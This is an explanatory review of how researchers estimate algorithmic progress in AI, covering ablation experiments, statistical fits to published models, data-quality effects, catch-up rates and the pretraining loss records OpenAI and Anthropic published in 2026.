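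The first version of the work, from 2025, reported a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. Anson Ho, lead author of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, discussed that version in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho thought it gave substantial support to the idea that algorithmic gains depend on scale, but objected to "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The scale dependence might change at larger budgets.

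### Comparison with the statistical estimate

Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the statistical estimate of 22,000 from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which is 6.5 times as high. They describe this estimate as covering 2012 to 2023, the span of the paper's dataset, but that paper calculated it for 2014 to 2023.

The starting year matters because the statistical estimate assumes steady exponential progress. If the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, eleven years of progress give a gain of about 93,000-fold, or 28 times the experimental total. The nine-year figure is the better comparison because nearly all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues count come from changes introduced in 2017 or later, so their total would be about the same for either starting year.

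The two estimates also cover different things. The statistical one includes improvements in training data, while Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that data selection, better tokenizers and many small innovations could account for the remaining gap. But their range of 485 to 35,860 includes 22,000, so errors in the extrapolation alone may explain the gap. Agreement to within a factor of ten only weakly supports either number.

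### Reference dependence

When a gain grows with compute, the apparent rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used as the reference. Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the compute budget. If the transformer's gain over the LSTM is ten times larger at the 2025 budget than at the 2018 budget, efficiency measured against the LSTM has risen by about 39% a year for seven years, even though the algorithm stayed the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, uses a similar example to argue that statistical estimates credit newer algorithms with gains that came from scaling up the transformer.

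Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain for a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows about fourfold a year. The gain rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. The growth rate changes with the compute budget when the baseline is transformers with Kaplan scaling.

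Each of the three rates correctly answers a different question. Someone asking how much compute a 2012 method would need today should measure against the LSTM. Someone asking whether developers have recently found better methods should measure against a recent model, because even without those methods, frontier developers would not be training a plain LSTM. A high growth rate measured against the LSTM is not evidence that researchers are still making discoveries at that pace.

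### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) also divided innovations by how their benefits change with scale. They called an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large compute budgets, and compute-dependent if it helps large models a lot but does little for small ones or even harms them. They classified the transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent.

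The experiments tested five innovations in GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, using versions with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps, and the experiments measured gains by comparing the number of steps needed to reach the same loss. Multi-query attention makes all attention heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. Sparse attention lets each position attend to only some of the earlier positions.

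| Change | Group | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encodings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

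In these experiments, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. In the smaller model, the first three gains multiply to 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. Gundlach and colleagues found more overlap between gains, but they tested different components and removed them from a finished modern design, while Sanderson and colleagues added theirs to a simpler one.

The results only weakly support dividing the changes into two groups. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these changes depended on scale too. The two model sizes are also too close together to establish a trend. Some figures for the larger model are inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention reached losses of 3.535 and 3.418 in the same number of steps that the baseline took to reach 3.542, so by the researchers'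 definition both gains should be at least 1.

For the transformer itself, Sanderson and colleagues used the 2017 translation results to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. This estimate compares single transformers with ensembles. Compared with the best earlier single model, the gain was only five- or sixfold.

Josephson (2025), a member of the team, suggests in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Multiplying the team's published estimates and taking logarithms, as Gundlach and colleagues do, gives 86% to 89%, close to their 88%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Sanderson and colleagues count mixture of experts as a compute-dependent advance with a 7- to 11-fold gain, whereas Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2-fold gain. The 11-fold estimate comes from comparing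 the GPU hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which also differed in many other ways.

Both teams agree that most of the gain came from very few innovations, above all the transformer. There are also smaller improvements that depend on scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that a modified transformer, Untied-Grow, had a scaling exponent of 0.1168, compared with 0.1113 for the standard design. Because the exponents are so close, the gain grows by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute.

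### Better data compared with better models

None of these experiments measured the effect of better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data explains most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress in recent years. Developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks they test their models on. Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge also points to developers' spending on data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

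Comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 does not isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3 also trained on more text. Millidge presents the argument as based on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it directly by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

In September 2026, two researchers reported such a test. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Each recipe included the architecture, optimizer and training settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more heavily filtered. Since losses on different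 datasets are not comparable, the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

| Change from 2019 to 2025, at 10^19 FLOP | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | About 15 | 1.57 |

Data accounts for about two-thirds of the two separate gains on a logarithmic scale. The researchers concluded that improvements in data and recipes were mostly independent, because adding one effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But if the compute gains were independent, the combined gain would be 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44, about three times what they measured. Effects that add in benchmark scores don't necessarily multiply when converted into compute, and the conversion can require extrapolation.

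Other evidence suggests that data has a sizable but variable effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the creators of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* compares the same modified transformer trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, a version selected for educational content. It projects that training on FineWeb would take 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute to reach GPT-3's benchmark scores. Untied-Grow's advantage in scaling exponent was about the same on both datasets.

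Nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, provides a rough check. It matches GPT-2's benchmark performance and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this could break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data, but this split is a guess made to fit the total.

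The benchmarks in the 2026 experiment probably favored improvements in data. Filtering web text for educational material should help with school-style questions more than with other tasks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that added scientific papers, code and legal texts, scored lower than models trained on OpenWebText, but they might have scored higher on tests of programming or law. The scores were also noisy. GPT-NeoX, a newer model recipe than GPT-2, scored higher than GPT-2 at smaller compute budgets but lower at 10^19 FLOP.

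The experiment also left out the two largest model-side gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified. The factor of 3.7 excludes the switch from LSTMs to transformers because GPT-2 was already a transformer. It also excludes the correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling because the researchers found the best model size for every combination of recipe and dataset. The 3.7 therefore covers mainly later refinements, for which Gundlach and colleagues also found a single-digit factor.

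The balance could shift in either direction with more compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train on only about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough to use without repetition. A much larger model would have to train on it many times over, which would increase the advantage of newer, bigger datasets. On the other hand, large models may have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering can leave too little text for them. The researchers also suspect that many changes to model design were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs stable and practical, which experiments at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure.

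## Statistical estimates from the record of published models

Researchers can also estimate algorithmic progress by comparing existing models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this method to how economists measure productivity growth, as the output growth left after accounting for growth in inputs such as labor. For AI models, the improvement left after accounting for training compute reflects better data and errors in the compute figures as well as better algorithms.

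### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI counted the training operations that newer image networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. They used open-source versions of well-known networks and set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level their version of AlexNet reached.

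| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The compute needed fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

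The factor of 44 depends on details of training. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and measuring from that point would have given a factor of 30. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often raised the measured gains of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4.

For English–French translation, Hernandez and Brown estimated that the transformer matched Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, with 61 times less compute. It matched GNMT, a stronger recurrent system, with only 9 times less. The choice of baseline changes the transformer's apparent gain by a factor of almost seven.

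### Replacing the threshold with a formula

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the target accuracy, because an old network can easily reach a low accuracy with more compute but may never reach a high one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months.

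They avoided choosing a target by fitting one formula to the accuracy of many published networks, building on a dataset of 124. Accuracy in the formula depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which can grow with time. The effective-compute part is

a + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

where a is a constant. Waiting one year therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154) ≈ 2.8. Refitting the formula to resampled data gave an average halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25 months. The corresponding gain in effective data was too small to distinguish from zero, so progress in vision mainly reduced the compute that networks needed, not the number of images.

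### Shapley values

A formula like this can also divide an improvement between algorithms and scale, but the split depends on which one changes first. Suppose an old network has an accuracy of 60%, and newer algorithms alone would raise it to 70%, more compute alone to 75%, and both together to 80%.

| Order of changes | Points credited to algorithms | Points credited to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first | 10 | 10 |
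| Compute first | 5 | 15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The Shapley value of a factor is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. In this example, algorithms get 37.5% of the credit and compute 62.5%. With three factors, there are six orders to average.

Using this method, Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 25% to 70% of the improvement between pairs of well-known vision models. The share was 65% from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but 44% from AlexNet to a large Vision Transformer. For the second pair, they also credited compute with 44% and additional images with 12%.

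### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same approach to text. The researchers collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models had all the necessary data: parameter count, training dataset size, publication date, and perplexity on WikiText or the Penn Treebank. The researchers used at most three models from each paper so that papers reporting many models would not dominate the results.

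They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both of its terms shrink over time:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication year and Y₀ is a reference year. The formula treats a model published in year Y as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Its effective number of parameters is N · e^((a/α)(Y − Y₀)), and its effective amount of data is D · e^((b/β)(Y − Y₀)).

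Since compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If one doubled every 24 months and the other every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The version they preferred gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also gives about 8 months, but with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. Halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold gain per year, and the 2-to-22-month interval corresponds to yearly gains from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold.

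Compounding the estimated average yearly rate over nine years gives the 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues compared with their experimental total, although no pair of models in the dataset directly shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Training compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period, so physical compute accounts for about 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

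The researchers also calculated Shapley values for the fall in perplexity between pairs of models.

| Comparison | Larger models and more data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

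Across all the pairs examined, scale received 60% to 95% of the credit and algorithms 5% to 40%. The share for algorithms was lower in later comparisons, probably because developers began to increase their training budgets faster around 2018. Algorithmic progress itself did not clearly slow after the transformer appeared.

The 21% in the third row is the credit for two years of average progress in "algorithms", which here also includes better training data. It is not the transformer's contribution, because the formula contains each model's year but not its architecture.

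### The separate estimate for the transformer

An extra factor in the formula represents the transformer's own contribution. It multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer by the same number and leaves other models unchanged. Fitted to 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, the factor was about 0.954, so a transformer's predicted loss was about 4.6% lower than that of a non-transformer of the same year, size and amount of data.

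They then calculated how much smaller a transformer could be, and how much less data it could use, while still matching the other model. The median compute-equivalent gain was 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, this is about 20% of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. By the same measure, Epoch AI estimates that the switch to Chinchilla scaling was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress.

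A 4.6% reduction in loss is worth so much compute because loss falls very slowly with compute in this fit. The two figures together imply a scaling exponent of about 0.024:

(1/0.954)^(1/0.024) ≈ 7

If the true exponent were larger, the same difference in loss would correspond to a smaller gain.

The estimated gain also barely changes with scale. It is 7.2 for a budget of 10^25 FLOP and 6.6 for 10^22, because the formula assumes that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest instead that the gain over a plain LSTM grows with compute. The two comparisons also use different baselines, since many of the published recurrent networks were much better than a plain one-layer LSTM.

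A figure of about 60 is sometimes quoted from this work, but the preprint's estimate is 7.2. The higher figure is close to the 61-fold gain over Seq2Seq that the preprint cites as an example, although the researchers also updated their data before publication.

### Selection bias

The formula assumes that all developers who publish in the same year have equally good algorithms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this assumption is false and can distort the estimate in either direction.

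Suppose the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, perhaps because they are better funded. Both advantages lower their models' loss, but the fit attributes both effects to data. It therefore overestimates β, the benefit of additional data, and underestimates b, the improvement over time. As a result, the estimated rate of progress, b/β, is too low.

The opposite can happen if good algorithms reduce the need for scale. A developer who can already release the best model with a modest dataset has less reason to collect a larger one. The fit then underestimates β and overestimates progress.

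Whitfill simulated both cases using the years and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. In both simulations, the true rate of progress in data efficiency was 45% a year.

| Correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size | Estimated progress per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% |
| 0 | 45% |
| −0.5 | 93% |

The exact sizes of these errors depend on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

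The real data give one hint about the direction of the bias. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. If selection bias caused the whole difference and the estimate of b were correct, the study would overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. An estimated gain of 2.8-fold a year would then fall to about 12% a year.

That correction is probably too large. The 2024 formula leaves out the irreducible loss, and this alone makes the fitted exponents smaller. The omission affects the estimated benefits of both time and data, so much of the error can cancel in the ratio. The researchers report that including an irreducible loss did not change their halving times in practice. Whitfill also calls the ninefold figure a first pass. Still, the figure suggests that progress was slower than the study estimated, whereas if better-funded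 developers have better algorithms, progress was faster than estimated.

### Allowing for differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated some of the differences that the 2024 study had ignored. They analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Their formula gives each major developer its own level of efficiency and each of three periods its own level of shared progress:

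ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score corrected for guessing. The last period has a value of 0.692 relative to the first, so the shared gain is 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, which gives a gain of roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the middle period already has a value of 0.702, so the model shows no further shared progress after about mid-2024. One possible reason is that Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024.

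DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. After adjusting for the period, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. Separate values for each developer remove only lasting differences between developers, so selection bias within each developer could remain.

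Scale still mattered most for the best models. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and in the fitted formula that growth accounts for more than the entire improvement in score. Shared progress and developer-specific methods also helped, but GPT-4.5 scored lower than the formula predicted from its compute and developer. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the 5,000-fold figure relies on an outside estimate. Mertens and colleagues found the same main pattern when they excluded models with such estimates.

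### Combining many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) linked 38 of them to build a longer record of 179 models. Its formula gives each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can therefore receive comparable capability values even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

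The researchers then assumed that capability rises by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because models of one generation share nearly the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. At constant compute, the capability of leading models rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly gain of

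e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The three generations gave yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20, and the range including statistical error was 1 to 50. The estimate from Llama 3.1 was the highest because its larger models gained less from their additional compute, so more of the industry's improvement is credited to algorithms. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raised the central estimate to 9.

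### Catch-up progress

The estimates that show the fastest progress measure how quickly developers match an existing model with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, takes this approach. It groups models by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fits a line to their compute over time.

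The median gain across the levels is 16-fold per year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgment, is about 60-fold. The individual levels range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold gain per year, which shows how unstable a line fitted to a handful of models can be.

One critic replied that the result depended on a few inefficient models, especially Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If a developer first reaches a score by using a lot of compute with a mediocre method, others can soon match it with much less, even if the best methods have barely improved. When the author reran the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models explained the result.

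Other criticisms still apply, namely that newer models are more likely to have been trained for popular benchmarks and that reasoning models use more compute per answer. For example, the newer of two Qwen models did better with about a tenth of the training compute, only seven and a half months later, but it wrote much longer answers. The overall estimate for catch-up progress was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

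### Why the yearly figures differ

| Estimate | Models from | Measure | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5 | 1.4–10 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Loss on text | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro | About 3.5 | Not given |
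| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up on ten benchmarks | 16–60 | 2–200 |

The estimates rise from top to bottom, but they differ in what they measure as well as in the period they cover, so the rise does not show that progress sped up. The 2024 study of language models covers only pretraining. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, the further training that makes a pretrained model better at following instructions and solving problems, but most compute figures include little or none of the compute used for post-training.

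Reasoning models made this difference larger. Epoch AI lists a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on difficult science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement as big as the transformer on some benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the highest score on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index does not adjust for compute, so it does not show how much of the faster progress came from algorithms.

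Catch-up estimates are higher partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so the gain looks large even though DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate for this reason, while the MIRI analysis includes them because developers can use distillation to catch up.

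In a February 2026 review of these estimates, Anson Ho of Epoch AI found ranges that together spanned 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess was 10-fold, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. But Ho noted that at that pace, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, should differ in efficiency by a factor of a million. Changes in architecture and training algorithms alone can hardly explain so large a gain, and better data probably accounts for much of it. A simpler comparison implies a lower rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU knowledge test with the same training compute.

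Researchers have not settled on one figure since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, gives 3- to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate based on what users pay to run open-weight models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on difficult science questions fell 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). This method avoids uncertain estimates of training compute, but it measures the cost of running a model rather than training it.

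### Dropout in these estimates

None of these estimates isolates dropout. Hernandez and Brown measured progress from AlexNet, which already used dropout, so their 44-fold gain excludes whatever dropout contributed to AlexNet. They attribute the gain mainly to sparser connections, batch normalization, residual connections, automated design and better-chosen network sizes. They also believe their method underestimates progress, because it cannot count the innovations that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible.

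The 2024 study of language models has a separate term for the transformer but none for dropout. Its data include results on the Penn Treebank, where dropout greatly lowered the perplexity of LSTMs from 2014 onward. The study's yearly trend probably includes some of that improvement, along with the effects of better tuning and other changes from the same years. Adding a term like the transformer's would not fix this, because dropout helps on heavily repeated text and hurts on fresh text, and a single factor cannot represent both effects.

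Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment that comes a little closer. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques, including dropout, the AdamW optimizer and rectified linear units. The test error fell by more than half without additional data or compute, but this was the combined effect of all the changes.

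## What AI companies' own measurements show

Outside researchers often have to guess how much compute a leading model took to train. The companies know this figure and their models' pretraining losses. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published those losses. OpenAI's fell much faster in 2026 than before. But neither company gave each model's training compute, so the losses alone don't show how much of the improvement came from algorithms and how much from scale.

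### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use this measure in shared safety standards. OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same held-out sample of its own code. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

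| Model | Date | Loss | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. The plausible range for that ratio is roughly 4 to 10, according to 机器之心. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

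Steady growth in compute would produce the opposite pattern. If compute grows by the same factor every year, then under a scaling law the reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction each year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. Either OpenAI's pretraining or something about the measurement changed around the start of 2026.

### Possible causes of the acceleration

One likely cause is that OpenAI had delayed scaling up its pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss. Larger models cost more to run for every user, so developers have a reason to keep improving smaller ones.

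Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought the loss back to GPT-4.5's level of 0.876. The further fall to 0.761 averages about 0.066 a year over the 21 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is still three times the rate before the break.

A rough calculation also suggests that the slow years were the unusual ones. It assumes that effective compute grew 11-fold a year, with training budgets growing fourfold and efficiency improving 2.8-fold, as estimated from published models. It uses the scaling exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues and starts from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904. The irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, so the table gives results for three possible values.

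| Assumed irreducible loss | Expected fall in one year | Extra compute needed to get from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 17 times |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 62 times |

All three expected falls are at least four times the 0.022 a year that OpenAI achieved before 2026, and the new pace of 0.156 is within their range. The exponent comes from web text and may differ for code.

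The last column shows why the losses do not separate compute from algorithms. Budgets that grow fourfold a year increase 32-fold in the two and a half years between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the first two assumptions, that growth alone could produce the whole fall in loss. Better algorithms or data could also have produced it on a constant budget. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Compute would explain the improvement if the new models fell on the same curve as the old ones, but algorithms or data would have to explain part of it if the new models fell below that curve.

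A change of tokenizer may have made the early years look flatter than they were. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a vocabulary about twice as large, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses do not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91/0.95 ≈ 0.96. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then represent an improvement of about 0.05. But the switch happened in 2024, so it cannot explain a sharp fall two years later.

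The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Random error is a weak explanation, because every model was scored on the same text and an unusually easy sample would have helped them all. A bias in favor of newer models is more plausible. Raschka cites the share of code in the training data as one of the routine choices that can improve pretraining. A model trained on more code would do better on OpenAI's test without predicting other text equally well. If OpenAI's models wrote part of the test code, newer models trained on similar output might also predict it better.

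### Anthropic's losses and training compute

Kaplan responded in December 2026 with Anthropic's losses. They are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only the trends are comparable.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
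| Claude Fable 5.2 | Fall 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

机器之心 describes the curve as much steeper in 2026, and the released models give this some support. Their loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It then fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, or about 0.031 a year using 机器之心's September date for Fable 5.2. The rate is only about 0.022 a year using November, when Anthropic announced the release in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Ending with the unreleased model gives 0.043 a year, roughly double the earlier rate, but this overstates the recent rate because it compares a model Anthropic had not yet released with one it had.

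The sevenfold acceleration therefore seems specific to OpenAI. This fits delayed scaling or a peculiarity of OpenAI's test better than an industry-wide discovery in early 2026.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 on less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far less. By the 6ND rule, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. It is about 170 times Chinchilla's training compute.

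Kaplan's claim is the most direct statement from a leading developer that algorithms mattered more than scale, but no one can verify it from the published figures. An upper limit for 2026 is of little use for estimating growth without a known starting point. A 2026 model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP had 90 times as much compute as Claude 1 if Claude 1 took 10^24 FLOP, but only nine times as much if it took 10^25. The claim is also about capabilities, so it covers improvements in post-training as well as pretraining.

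Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to run experiments, generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

### Models with similar loss and different abilities

Kaplan's post gives several examples of models with almost the same pretraining loss but widely different capabilities. Anthropic measures capability with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The last column of the table has Epoch AI's own scores, from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

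| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
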